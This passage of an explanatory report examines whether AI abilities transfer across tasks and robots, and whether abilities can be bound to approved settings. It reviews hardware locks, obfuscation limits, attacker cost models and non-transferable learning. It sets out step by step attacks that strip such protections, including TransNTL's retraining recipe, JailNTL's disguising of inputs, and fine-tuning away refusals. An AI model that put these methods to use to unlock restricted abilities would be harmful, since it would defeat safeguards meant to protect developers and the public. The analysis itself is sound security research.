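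A later model, Claude Opus 5, gives better evidence about the cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model not specifically trained for hacking tasks, but it was better at them than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Quartz (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But Opus 5 turned them into working exploits in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

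General training therefore seems enough to make a model good at finding flaws, but whether it is enough for writing exploits is less certain. If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview also holds for Mythos 5, something other than hacking practice must explain why Opus 5 fell so far behind. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes part of the gap to the lack of hacking practice but suspects that size also matters, because a larger model gains most on the most complex tasks. Comparing two models of the same size, one with hacking practice and one without, would help settle the question.

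If hacking ability comes mostly from targeted practice, a company can avoid much of it by leaving that practice out of training, but a group with a good open-weight model could add it fairly cheaply. If the ability instead comes with general programming skill, anyone who builds a good enough coding model will get it whether they want it or not.

### From one robot to another

A robot's policy is the model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", into movements. Moving a policy to another robot is difficult because the new robot may have different joints, cameras or grippers. A command that closes one robot's gripper around a cup may make another robot knock the cup over.

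For years, researchers usually trained a separate policy for each robot. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project of 21 institutions, combined more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. To train one policy on data from several robot arms, the researchers expressed every action as seven numbers for the gripper's motion, rotation and opening. They did not fully align the robots' coordinates, so the policy had to infer from the images which robot it was controlling.

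For robots with little data of their own, the shared policy succeeded about 50% more often than policies made for each robot. For robots with a lot of data, a small shared policy did worse than the robot-specific policies, but a much larger shared policy did better. Negative transfer can thus occur when a model is too small to learn everything at once. The larger policy was also about three times as successful at skills that appeared only in another robot's data. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed that robot's data from training.

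Later work tested moves to a different robot and to a different home. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that tasks demonstrated only on one two-armed robot also worked on a humanoid and on another two-armed robot. The training data covered all three robots, so the result does not show that abilities carry over to a robot the policy was never trained on. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the robot stayed the same, and the policy cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in its training data.

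Only about 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of π0.5's training came from mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest included movement data from other robots, as well as images and text from the web. Leaving out the data from other robots made the model noticeably worse. The number of homes in the training data also mattered. With about 100 homes, the model did almost as well in a new home as a model trained in that home.

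General-purpose models are also improving at robot control. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test with simulated robots, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic ran the test itself, and it is unclear from the scores how much of the gain came from general ability rather than practice on similar tasks. Simulation also leaves out many of the difficulties of real homes, such as worn parts and objects that slip or bend unexpectedly.

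### From benchmarks to paid work

By 2025, the best language models did well on difficult exams in science, law and programming, so it was reasonable to expect them to be useful for paid work in many fields. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Remote Labor Index*, using 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. An AI agent received the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

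The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many attempts failed because the work was incomplete or poor, or because files did not open. Exams tested knowledge and reasoning in short, self-contained questions, but these projects also required an agent to use specialised software, check how the result looked and keep many files consistent. An agent with most of the required abilities could still fail, because one serious fault was enough for a client to reject the whole project.

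About 13 months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the first result. At that score, one general-purpose model can do about two in five of these very different projects to a professional standard. The low score in 2025 therefore didn't reflect a lasting barrier between benchmarks and paid work.

The increase does not show how much ability transferred from other tasks. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models directly on office work, design and professional software, and this training could raise the score without any transfer between fields. The software around the models has also improved. As with exploits, a moderate gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the number of projects that succeed. The projects also exclude much of what workers do, such as talking with a client during a project or cooperating with a team.

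Other scores in Anthropic's comparison suggest that success at this kind of work is still hard to predict from similar tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were about equal on AA-Briefcase, another test of professional work, with ratings of 1,800 and 1,785. But on the Remote Labor Index, Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, about half of Fable 5.2's score.

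## Why tie an AI system's abilities to one setting, and could it work in principle?

A bank with an unusually good coding assistant may want to use it widely without letting rivals or criminals use it too. Binding is meant to allow this by making an ability depend on something present only in an approved setting, such as approved data, a secret key, a particular chip or the developer's own servers. If someone moves the model without it, the model should work badly or not at all.

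Binding interests companies because good models are expensive to build, and it interests safety researchers because some abilities are dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists two forms of binding among the ways to limit the spread of dangerous AI: models that run only on specific hardware, and models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock new dangerous abilities. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the most important work in AI security. Using secure areas of the hardware to protect models while they run came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

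### The argument for binding

The safety argument has four premises:

1. Safeguards against misuse belong largely to the setting in which a model runs.
2. Someone who uses the model's abilities in another setting escapes those safeguards.
3. An ability that needs something found only in the approved setting will fail elsewhere.
4. Replacing or removing that dependency costs too much to be worthwhile.

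Much of what protects a closed model is outside its weights. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's plans to monitor requests for signs of misuse and to limit some models to vetted users. Both measures require the developer to control access. When safeguards come with the model, users can often remove them. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, note that users could disable the image generator Stable Diffusion's filter for offensive pictures by deleting a few lines of code. Copying a model's weights also copies its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can remove that tendency. The main exception is a model that never learned the dangerous material. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence for open-weight models.

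Someone who steals a model and escapes the developer's safeguards still needs hardware and practical skills. People can also misuse a model on the developer's own servers by tricking it into answering, and tying its abilities to one setting doesn't prevent that. But a developer that notices such misuse can close the account, while nobody can recall a copy of the model. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved applicants, but someone soon leaked it online.

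The premise that a dependent ability fails elsewhere is true almost by definition, but only if the ability itself has the dependency. Suppose the bank's assistant checks for a licence key when it starts and then runs normally. A programmer can delete the check, and the assistant will still be able to repair software because the repairs don't require the key. They do require the information in the bank's fault records. A good binding would make the key as necessary as those records.

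The premise about how much work an attacker would need is the most doubtful. Someone with a copy of the model can experiment on it in private for months and try again after each failure. The developer has to choose a defence before losing control of the copy and can't repair it afterwards. The attacker may also start with weights that already contain most of the ability, so restoring the rest could take far less work than training it from scratch.

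### How the idea developed

Early proposals controlled who could use a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, describe two from 2020, one that encrypts every weight with a secret key and one that derives the key from one device's hardware fingerprint. They object that an authorised user could still apply the model to any data, and that anyone with a leaked key could use the model.

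Their alternative, "applicability authorization", controls which data a model works on. For example, a company could train a recommendation system on adults' data and make it work badly for teenagers. Their method, non-transferable learning, trains a model to do well on one kind of data and badly on others.

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to protect intellectual property. Henderson and colleagues applied a similar idea to preventing misuse, proposing "self-destructing" models that remain useful for their intended tasks but resist retraining for harmful ones. They hoped an attacker "would rather start from scratch" than use such a model.

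A 2024 forum post, *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, credits both works and gives the problem a more general name. Training-time domain authorization means making it "impossible, hard, or expensive" to train a model towards a specified set of behaviours. The post argues that a model that behaves safely is still unsafe if someone can easily train it to behave unsafely. It assumes that the defender cannot access the model after it is released or stolen. It leaves open whether any method could prevent such training in principle or only make it more expensive.

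In a 2026 position paper, Siddiqui and colleagues classify these methods as "capability control", which they want developers to treat as a separate goal from alignment, or making models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context because an explanation that is appropriate in a classroom may be harmful elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that apply in every context. Its strictest form competes with binding because it aims to make an ability unavailable to everyone, including approved users.

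### Binding or removal?

A thief can't unlock an ability that has been completely removed from a model's weights. But removal also takes the ability away from people with good reasons to use it. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, where vaccine developers need some of the same knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen. Shah and colleagues call complete removal ideal, but say it has "remained elusive technically" and may do too much damage to beneficial uses.

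Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is also difficult. Developers have to find nearly all of it, and a capable model may work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless facts. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that removal is still worthwhile because it makes an ability harder to bring out, and most realistic attackers have limited resources.

Binding a model to one setting could in theory leave its virology knowledge available to a vaccine laboratory but useless to a thief. However, the ability still exists somewhere. If all of it is in the locked weights, a thief who steals them needs only the key. If the developer keeps part of the model on its own servers, the thief lacks that part, but the laboratory can't use the model without a connection.

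### Three kinds of attacker

A customer of an online service can only send queries and read the answers, so keeping the weights on a server already prevents a direct copy. Locking the weights to a chip adds no protection against this customer, because the answers come from a system that the developer has properly unlocked. The remaining danger is distillation, or training a student model on the answers, which can transfer much of a skill under favourable conditions. Binding must therefore limit how many answers the customer can collect or how much a student model can learn from them.

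A more powerful attacker has the weights but not the approved key, chip or data. This attacker can read every number in the file and delete any part of the program around it. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, design their locks against an attacker of this kind, who knows a model's weights and architecture but has no authorised hardware. To succeed, binding must make the model useless to such an attacker.

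Attackers who also have training data and computing power can retrain the model, so a lock that stops people who only run the weights might fail within a day of fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues distinguish two ways to make retraining harder: the model can need more examples to learn the forbidden task, or it can need more computing. The first would hinder an attacker who has only 50 examples, and the second would hinder one who has plenty of data but a single chip. A government might have enough data and computing power to overcome either. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that even removing an ability may fail against an attacker with the weights, the training data and unlimited resources, and binding the ability to one setting is unlikely to do better.

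Some attackers have more than one kind of access. An employee of an approved company may have both the locked weights and the chip that unlocks them. This person can run the model as often as they like, collect its answers and train an unlocked copy on them without tampering with the lock.

### Why no tool can hide every program's secrets

A lock inside a model would be much safer if nobody could understand how it worked. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is unintelligible. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined an ideal version, called a virtual black box, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. Someone could efficiently learn nothing from the rewritten code that they couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. An attacker who held the weights would then be no better off than a customer. But Barak and colleagues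 proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

Their proof starts with two random secret strings, α and β, and two programs:

- C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros if its input is anything else.
- D takes another program as its input and runs that program on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only run C has to guess α to see anything but zeros. If α is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a computer checking a billion billion per second would take about 10 trillion years to try them all. D doesn't help, because it also outputs 0 for practically any program this person could write. They therefore can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros.

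Someone with the code can immediately tell C from the program that always outputs zeros by giving the code to D, which outputs 1 for C and 0 for the other program. Scrambling C's code makes no difference, because the scrambled version still turns α into β. The code therefore reveals a fact that queries don't. Barak and colleagues showed that this also happens with a single program by combining C and D, with a switch that selects which one runs. They used encryption to extend the result to circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed size and might be unable to take in their own code.

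So no general tool can perfectly hide the locks in all programs, but a developer may need to hide only one lock in one model. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and say that other ways of making programs unintelligible could still be useful for protecting software. Their proof exposes a single bit of information about a program built to expose it, and doesn't provide a way to remove a lock from a neural network.

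Hiding a secret is not always enough either. Aaronson (2011) notes in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* that, under strong assumptions, cryptographers can obfuscate a program that only checks a password. But an attacker who can't discover the password may still be able to remove the check.

### Copying a program by running it

Aaronson's main subject is copy protection, which would let people run a program on their own computers but not duplicate it. Ordinary computers can't provide this, because anyone who can read information can copy it. Aaronson asked whether storing programs in quantum states, which nobody can copy in general, could prevent duplication. It might, but not if someone can efficiently learn what the program does from its outputs.

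The proof is that the owner of a protected program can run it on any input, which is all the access a learning algorithm needs. The owner runs the algorithm, gets a new program that does the same thing, and can make as many more as they like.

Suppose a program multiplies three numbers by three secret weights and adds the results. Entering (1, 0, 0) returns the first weight, and entering (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) returns the other two. The owner can therefore copy the program without opening it. If the program is stored as a quantum state, reading an answer could damage it, but Aaronson shows that the damage is tiny when the answer is nearly certain. Copies are about as accurate as the method used to learn them, so a method that gets 5% of inputs wrong produces copies that get about 5% wrong.

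Aaronson sets aside schemes that rely on repeated contact with a server. Such schemes can avoid giving the user the program, but a user who can send enough queries can still learn what it does.

Whether the theorem applies to a language model depends on how learnable the model is. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning models in which a small number of logits approximately determine the rest. Logits are the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. The researchers believe that such models reasonably approximate modern language models. However, the algorithm relies on queries that return logits, and a customer who sees only text has much less information.

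In these theorems, "efficient" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A method that needs n³ queries counts as efficient, but if n is a million, that is 10¹⁸ queries, which would cost $10 trillion at a thousandth of a cent each. So a model can be efficiently learnable in theory and still far too expensive to copy this way. Aaronson also proved that an attacker with unlimited computing power can break any copy protection, including the quantum kind. Real attackers have limited budgets, and neither theorem gives the cost of defeating a particular binding.

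### The cost test

Henderson and colleagues' goal, that an attacker would rather start from scratch, compares the cost of defeating the protection with the cost of training a new model. They also point out that attackers can simply turn to an equally capable open model if one exists. A sensible attacker will choose the cheapest of the three routes:

attacker's cost = lowest of (defeating the binding, training a new model, adapting a substitute)

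An attacker will therefore leave the bound model alone only if defeating the binding costs more than the cheapest substitute that would serve the attacker's purpose about as well. The cost of a substitute includes any training needed to make it that good.

The following numbers are invented. A company has a model that is very good at finding security holes. Without binding, a thief could set up and run a stolen copy for $50,000. Training a comparable model would cost $20 million, and adapting an open-weight model to the same standard would cost $400,000.

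| Situation | Defeat the binding | Adapt a substitute | Train a new model | Attacker's cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak binding | $80,000 | $400,000 | $20 million | Defeat the binding |
| Strong binding | $2 million | $400,000 | $20 million | Adapt a substitute |
| Strong binding, no substitute | $2 million | – | $20 million | Defeat the binding |

The weak binding adds only $30,000 to the thief's costs. The strong one makes the thief turn to a substitute, which raises the cost of the ability from $50,000 to $400,000. This would stop a criminal with $100,000 to spend but not a government. Making the strong binding ten times stronger would not raise the cost further, because the thief would already be using the substitute.

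When no substitute is available, the same binding fails Henderson and colleagues' test, because defeating it still costs only a tenth as much as starting from scratch. But it protects more than it does when a substitute exists, because nobody with less than $2 million can get the ability. A binding can therefore be worth having even if some attackers would pay to defeat it.

Binding is less effective if attackers share their work. One group might spend $2 million on unlocking the model and then publish the unlocked weights, and everyone else would again pay only $50,000. For a model that many people want, the protection therefore depends on whether anyone who can defeat the binding is willing to give away the result. Substitutes also get cheaper as open-weight models improve, so binding may only delay the spread of an ability. A delay can still help, for example if software companies use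 the time to fix the security holes that the model finds.

### What binding costs everyone else

Binding also affects people with no bad intentions, who benefit from being able to move a model. *OML* (2024), which looks for a compromise between open access and owners' control, warns that offering a model only through the owner's servers can lead to monopoly, excessive prices and privacy problems. The owner can filter requests, alter answers or replace the model without the user's consent. If the bank could move its coding assistant to another provider, it could leave when the service got worse, and being able to leave would help it negotiate a better price.

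Outside researchers benefit from portability too. The SafetyCore tests and the audit of Llama hosts both required researchers to have their own copy of the model. Henderson and colleagues support stronger protections, but they quote the argument that open access is critical to research on AI safety and on how models work internally. They add that some researchers can't afford to host a model for others, so allowing access only through a server may prevent them from sharing their work.

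Portable models are also more resilient. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it when the internet connection fails or the developer goes out of business. If the model runs only with authorization from the developer's server, it stops working in both cases. A model tied to one type of chip could become unusable when the manufacturer stops making that chip.

Supporters of binding can reply that only hazardous abilities need it. Most people who use a model for translation or accounting would lose nothing if its detailed knowledge of pathogens were available only to approved laboratories. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that would sort a model's outputs into risk categories and check whether the user has the verification each category requires, such as proof of working at a recognised institution. *Capability-Gated Language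 Models* (2026) describes a service that uses a single set of weights for many users and removes different abilities for different people.

This would avoid much of the harm to competition and research, but users can pool their answers. *Capability-Gated Language Models* therefore assesses security by everything a group of users can obtain together. Barring a user from several subjects at once may also make the model less useful to them than separate tests of each restriction would suggest.

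Separating hazardous abilities from ordinary ones may be harder still. Detailed instructions for enhancing a pathogen are probably easier to separate than hacking, which takes much the same skills as repairing software. *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety* acknowledges that specifying which domains to forbid is extraordinarily hard, but says agreement should be easier on some, such as weapons development and fraud. Developers may also have a commercial interest in restricting too many abilities, because restrictions that stop criminals can also keep customers from leaving.

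## Can a model be trained to work only on approved data?

Non-transferable learning trains a model to do well on approved data and badly on forbidden data, so a thief has no separate check to delete. The two kinds of data usually show the same things in different ways. For example, a model might read house numbers in photographs but fail on the same digits written by hand.

Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, which sort images into a fixed set of categories. On simple images, the training can reduce accuracy on forbidden data to the level of guessing, with little loss on approved data. But much of the ability usually stays in the weights, and researchers have found several ways to restore it.

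### How to train a model to fail

Training normally reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Cross-entropy is a common loss, used for example in distillation. For a single answer, it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right category, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.

Wang and colleagues calculate a loss of this kind twice, as L_S on approved data and as L_A on forbidden data. In its simplest form, their training tries to make the following number as low as possible:

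L = L_S − min(b, a × L_A)

The minus sign means that L falls when the model gets worse at forbidden data. The factor a controls how much this effect counts, and b caps it. Wang and colleagues set a to 0.1 and b to 1. If L_S is 0.1 and L_A is 3, then a × L_A is 0.3, and L is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. If L_A rises to 8, L falls to −0.7. Once L_A reaches 10, the cap keeps L at −0.9, and only better performance on approved data can lower it further.

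Without the cap, this training could ruin the model. Guessing among ten categories gives a loss of about 2.3, so completely forgetting the approved task would add about 2.2 to L. But raising L_A from 10 to 40 would subtract 3, so L would still fall.

The simple form has another weakness. An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers called a representation, and a final part that uses this list to choose a category. Wang and colleagues expected the simple form to change mainly the final part. Somebody with a few labelled forbidden images could then retrain that part and get the ability back. Their full method therefore also pushes the representations of approved and forbidden images apart. It measures the gap between them with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

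MMD = average similarity of two approved images + average similarity of two forbidden images − 2 × average similarity of an approved and a forbidden image

The similarity of two images is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between their representations. It is 1 for identical representations and almost 0 for distant ones. Suppose the representation is the number 0 for every approved image and 1 for every forbidden one. Then the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 1.26. If the representation of every forbidden image were 2 instead, the MMD would be 1.96, close to the maximum of 2.

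The full method multiplies the loss on forbidden data by this gap:

L = L_S − min(b, a × L_A × L_dis)

L_dis is the MMD times a scaling factor, with its own cap. Because the loss on forbidden data is multiplied by L_dis, wrong answers on that data lower L only if the representations also differ.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five collections of digit images. One, MNIST, contains handwritten digits on a plain background, and another, MNIST-M, combines those digits with varied backgrounds. An ordinary model trained on MNIST-M scored 97.0% on MNIST. After non-transferable learning with MNIST as the forbidden data, it scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on MNIST-M, the approved data, fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. Across all pairs of collections, accuracy on forbidden data fell by about 80% of its original value, and accuracy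 on approved data by 1% to 2%.

This version needs examples of the forbidden data, which a developer may not have. For such cases, Wang and colleagues generate stand-ins from the approved data:

1. They train an image generator to imitate the approved images, so that it can draw, say, a 7 on request.
2. They push the generator's images away from the approved ones, to several set distances, while checking that a 7 still looks like a 7.
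3. They repeat this with different parts of the generator frozen, so that the images change in different ways.
4. They use the resulting images as the forbidden data.

With these stand-ins, the MNIST-M model's accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.0% to 14.7%, almost as far as with real examples. But the MNIST accuracy of a model trained on computer-generated digits fell only from 60.4% to 39.2%. The stand-ins can only prepare a model for the kinds of difference that the generator produces.

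Another version trains the model to work only on approved images that carry a faint pattern, or patch. The developer adds the patch by slightly raising the red value of every pixel in an even-numbered row or column. The forbidden data includes the same images without the patch and generated stand-ins with and without it. A model trained this way on MNIST scored 98.5% on MNIST images with the patch and 13.0% on average on everything else. Models for the other four collections scored between 89% and 99% on their approved images, and between 9% and 19% elsewhere.

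The highest score on any forbidden digits was 42.7%, by the MNIST-M model on MNIST images with the patch. The score was probably this high because the two collections contain the same kind of handwriting. Similarly, a model for one collection of photographs, CIFAR-10, scored 42.3% on patched images from another, STL-10. Wang and colleagues argue that 42.7% is low enough to discourage unauthorised users. Their argument is reasonable for reading digits, but the score is still about four times the accuracy of guessing.

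Anyone who knows the patch's pattern can also add it to an image with a few lines of code, and Wang and colleagues left this problem of forgery to later work. A forged patch usually would not make the model work on images of a forbidden kind, but it would for ordinary images of the approved kind.

### Harder images

Digits are among the easiest images to classify. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, introduced a benchmark called NTLBench and used it to compare five methods on nine datasets. Besides the original method, they tested:

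- CUTI-domain, which also trains the model to fail on forbidden images redrawn in the style of the approved ones
- CUPI-domain, a similar method
- H-NTL, which separates what an image shows from its style, and makes the model judge forbidden images by style alone
- *SOPHON* (2024), whose main purpose is to resist retraining.

The table compares four of the methods with ordinary training on digits and on DomainNet. DomainNet contains photographs, sketches, paintings and other styles of image showing the same kinds of object. Each number is an average over several pairs of approved and forbidden data.

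| Method | Digits, approved | Digits, forbidden | DomainNet, approved | DomainNet, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.7% | 56.0% | 45.6% | 9.9% |
| Original method | 95.6% | 12.2% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| CUTI-domain | 97.0% | 9.5% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| H-NTL | 97.5% | 9.6% | 33.3% | 2.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 96.7% | 8.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

On DomainNet, three of the four methods destroyed most of the model's ability to classify approved images, which they were supposed to preserve. The ordinary model already scored below 10% on the forbidden images, so there was little ability there to remove. The model was small and the images were only 64 pixels wide, so the task was difficult even with ordinary training. A larger model might have been able to learn to classify the approved images while failing on the forbidden ones.

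The losses were smaller on most other datasets. Across all nine, the five methods lowered accuracy on approved data by an average of 4.0 to 13.4 percentage points, depending on the method. A company might accept a 4-point drop to protect a valuable model, but a 13-point drop would be hard to justify to customers.

### Recovering the ability from approved data

The original method at first seemed hard to undo. Wang and colleagues trained models to fail on images with a patch, then tried six techniques for removing hidden marks, including fine-tuning on 30% of the approved training data. The models' accuracy on the patched images never rose above about 16%.

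Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, found an overlooked weakness in these techniques. When they added a little noise to approved images, the models often put most of them into the same category they used for forbidden images, and did so with great confidence. An ordinary model, by contrast, becomes less confident when its input is unfamiliar.

The failure had therefore spread much further than the developer intended. This helps an attacker, because distorted approved images can take the place of forbidden images that the attacker doesn't have. Hong and colleagues' attack, TransNTL, uses them as follows:

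1. Take a small labelled sample of the approved data, about a tenth of the training set.
2. Make distorted copies of the images by adding noise, speckles or blur.
3. Find the type of distortion that changes the model's answers the most.
4. Train the model to give the distorted images the same answers as the clean ones, while it continues to practise on the correct labels.
5. Favour weights that still work well after small changes, which helps the repair carry over to other kinds of image.

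The fourth step produces most of the gain in accuracy. With CIFAR-10 approved and STL-10 forbidden, a model trained with the original method scored 10.1% on STL-10 after fine-tuning on the clean images alone. Adding the distorted copies raised its accuracy to 44.8%, and the last step raised it to 49.7%. An ordinary model scored 68.5%.

NTLBench repeated the attack on all five methods, again using CIFAR-10 and STL-10. It also tested attackers who have forbidden images but no labels for them. These attackers can use source-free domain adaptation techniques, which typically treat some of the model's own guesses as provisional labels, improve those labels by comparing similar images, and train the model on them. Wang and colleagues had predicted that such techniques would fail against their method. The table gives accuracy on forbidden images before and after each attack, with the most successful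 of six adaptation techniques in the last column. An ordinary model scored 65.7%.

| Method | Before | After TransNTL | After the best adaptation without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.9% | 44.3% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 42.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 43.6% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 56.7% |

For the four methods that began near 10%, TransNTL recovered 62% to 96% of the accuracy the protection had removed. None of them lost more than 4 percentage points of accuracy on approved images. So anyone with the weights and a modest amount of approved data, as a licensed customer might have, could remove most of the protection without using any forbidden images.

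Adaptation without labels was less dependable. The best technique against the original method reduced accuracy on approved images from 83.9% to 71.5%, and another reduced accuracy to chance on both approved and forbidden images. An attacker would probably have to try several techniques, and would need at least a few labelled images to tell which one worked. Ordinary fine-tuning is easier for attackers with plenty of labelled forbidden images, and *SOPHON* reports that earlier methods cannot resist it.

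An attacker might do just as well by training a new model on the same tenth of the approved data, since small image classifiers take little compute to train.

Hong and colleagues also proposed defending against TransNTL by including distorted images in the original training and teaching the model to treat them as approved. With this defence, CUTI-domain's accuracy on STL-10 stayed at 10.0% after the attack, compared with 62.3% without the defence. On VisDA, where the approved images are computer-generated and the forbidden ones are photographs, accuracy still rose from 7.0% to 23.6%. The defence covers only the distortions that the developer included, and an attacker can look for others.

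### Disguising the data

TransNTL has to change the model's weights, so a developer could stop it by keeping the model on a server. But Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, bypassed the protection without changing the weights. Their attack, JailNTL, alters the forbidden images until the model treats them as approved.

The attacker trains a network to redraw forbidden images in the style of approved ones, against a second network trained to distinguish the disguised images from real approved ones. A third network has to turn each disguised image back into the original, which it could not do if the disguise had turned a cat into a truck. The attacker also sends disguised images to the protected model and adjusts the disguise until the model's confidence and the spread of its answers across categories are similar to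 those for approved images.

This takes 1% of the approved data, some unlabelled forbidden images, and access to the model's scores for each category. The table shows accuracy on forbidden images. The last column is for ordinary models that Hong, Shen and Liu trained on the same pairs of datasets.

| Approved data → forbidden data | Original method, before and after | CUTI-domain, before and after | Ordinary model |
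|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 9.8% → 61.4% | 9.0% → 64.7% | 68.5% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 11.0% → 39.8% | 9.9% → 43.5% | 62.4% |
| VisDA, generated images → photographs | 6.7% → 21.7% | 10.0% → 25.4% | 34.0% |

Xiang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on VisDA to the larger difference between its two kinds of image. But the ordinary model also did badly there, so the attack still recovered more than half of what the protection had removed.

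A server could hide the scores and return only the category name, but this would hardly have helped on the first pair of datasets. A simpler disguise that didn't use the model's scores still reached 59.6% against the original method, less than 2 points below the full attack. The scores were somewhat more useful in the opposite direction, from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, where the simpler disguise reached 32.3%, compared with 39.8% for the full attack.

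The same idea might work against other kinds of model. If the bank trained its coding assistant to repair only the bank's software, the assistant would have to recognise that software by features such as its naming conventions or file layout. A thief could rewrite another program to follow the same conventions, ask the assistant to repair it, and then change the names back.

### Why the ability survives

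JailNTL's success is good evidence that non-transferable learning mostly hides an ability instead of removing it. The attack did not change the weights, so a model that classified 61.4% of the disguised images correctly must already have been able to recognise the objects in them.

One reason is that the approved task needs the same knowledge. A model that can recognise a cat in one collection of photographs has learned about ears, fur and whiskers, which look much the same in another. If training removed this knowledge, the model would fail on approved images too. The model can more easily learn to tell the collections apart and give a useless answer whenever an image seems to come from the wrong one.

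The training objective allows a model to move its representations of all forbidden images to a distant region without losing the details that distinguish a cat from a truck. This can satisfy both loss terms, because L_A measures only whether the answers are wrong and L_dis measures only whether the representations are far apart. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern, in which forbidden images form a separate cluster that the model often assigns to a single category.

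Some later methods train the model to give specific wrong answers, which is more stable than rewarding errors in general. One of them, DSO, replaces each correct label with the next one on the list, so that a 3 becomes a 4. If the training worked perfectly, the model would score zero on the forbidden data, but a user who noticed the pattern could recover every correct answer by moving back one place on the list. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the ability.

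As a useful side effect, the hidden failure makes the model harder to copy by some forms of distillation. An attacker without any real data can train a generator to produce images for which the copy (the student) and the original model (the teacher) give different answers, and then train the student to match the teacher's answers. Hong, Chen and colleagues found that a non-transferable teacher disrupts this process. The teacher's answers to forbidden images are so unusual that the generator increasingly produces such images, and the student learns the useless answers along with the useful ones.

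They also found that an attacker can reduce this problem by sorting the generated images. Small changes to an image easily alter the teacher's answer if the image resembles approved data, but rarely if it resembles forbidden data. The attacker can use this difference to separate the two kinds, then train the student to match the teacher on the first and disagree with it on the second. The student then does much better on the approved task. This does not by itself enable the student to do the forbidden task, so it matters more to a developer worried about copying than one worried about misuse.

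### From images to language

Zeng and Lu applied the idea to text in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (2022). They used BERT, a language model with 109 million weights, and a test in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from five sources: fiction, government documents, travel guides, telephone conversations and the online magazine Slate. They treated one source as approved and another as forbidden.

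Their method needs no labels for the forbidden text, so it cannot reward wrong answers directly. Instead, it uses the MMD to push the model's representations of approved and forbidden text apart, and trains an additional classifier to distinguish them. An ordinary model trained on travel guides scored 80.4% on government documents, while the protected model scored 34.6%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Across all pairs of sources, accuracy on forbidden text fell to between 32.6% and 40.0%, while accuracy on approved text fell by about 1% on average.

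Zeng and Lu also wanted paying members to be able to use the same model on the forbidden text, so they made two versions of a secret key. The first is a fixed sentence that the member puts before the input: "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others." Training moves the representations of forbidden text with this sentence closer to those of approved text, while still pushing away the representations of forbidden text without it. The second is a small adapter with 99,000 weights, less than 0.1% of the model's size, that converts forbidden text into something the model treats as approved.

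| Condition | Average accuracy on forbidden text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.0% |
| Protected model, no key | about 36% |
| Protected model, password sentence | 69.7% |
| Protected model, adapter | 74.4% |

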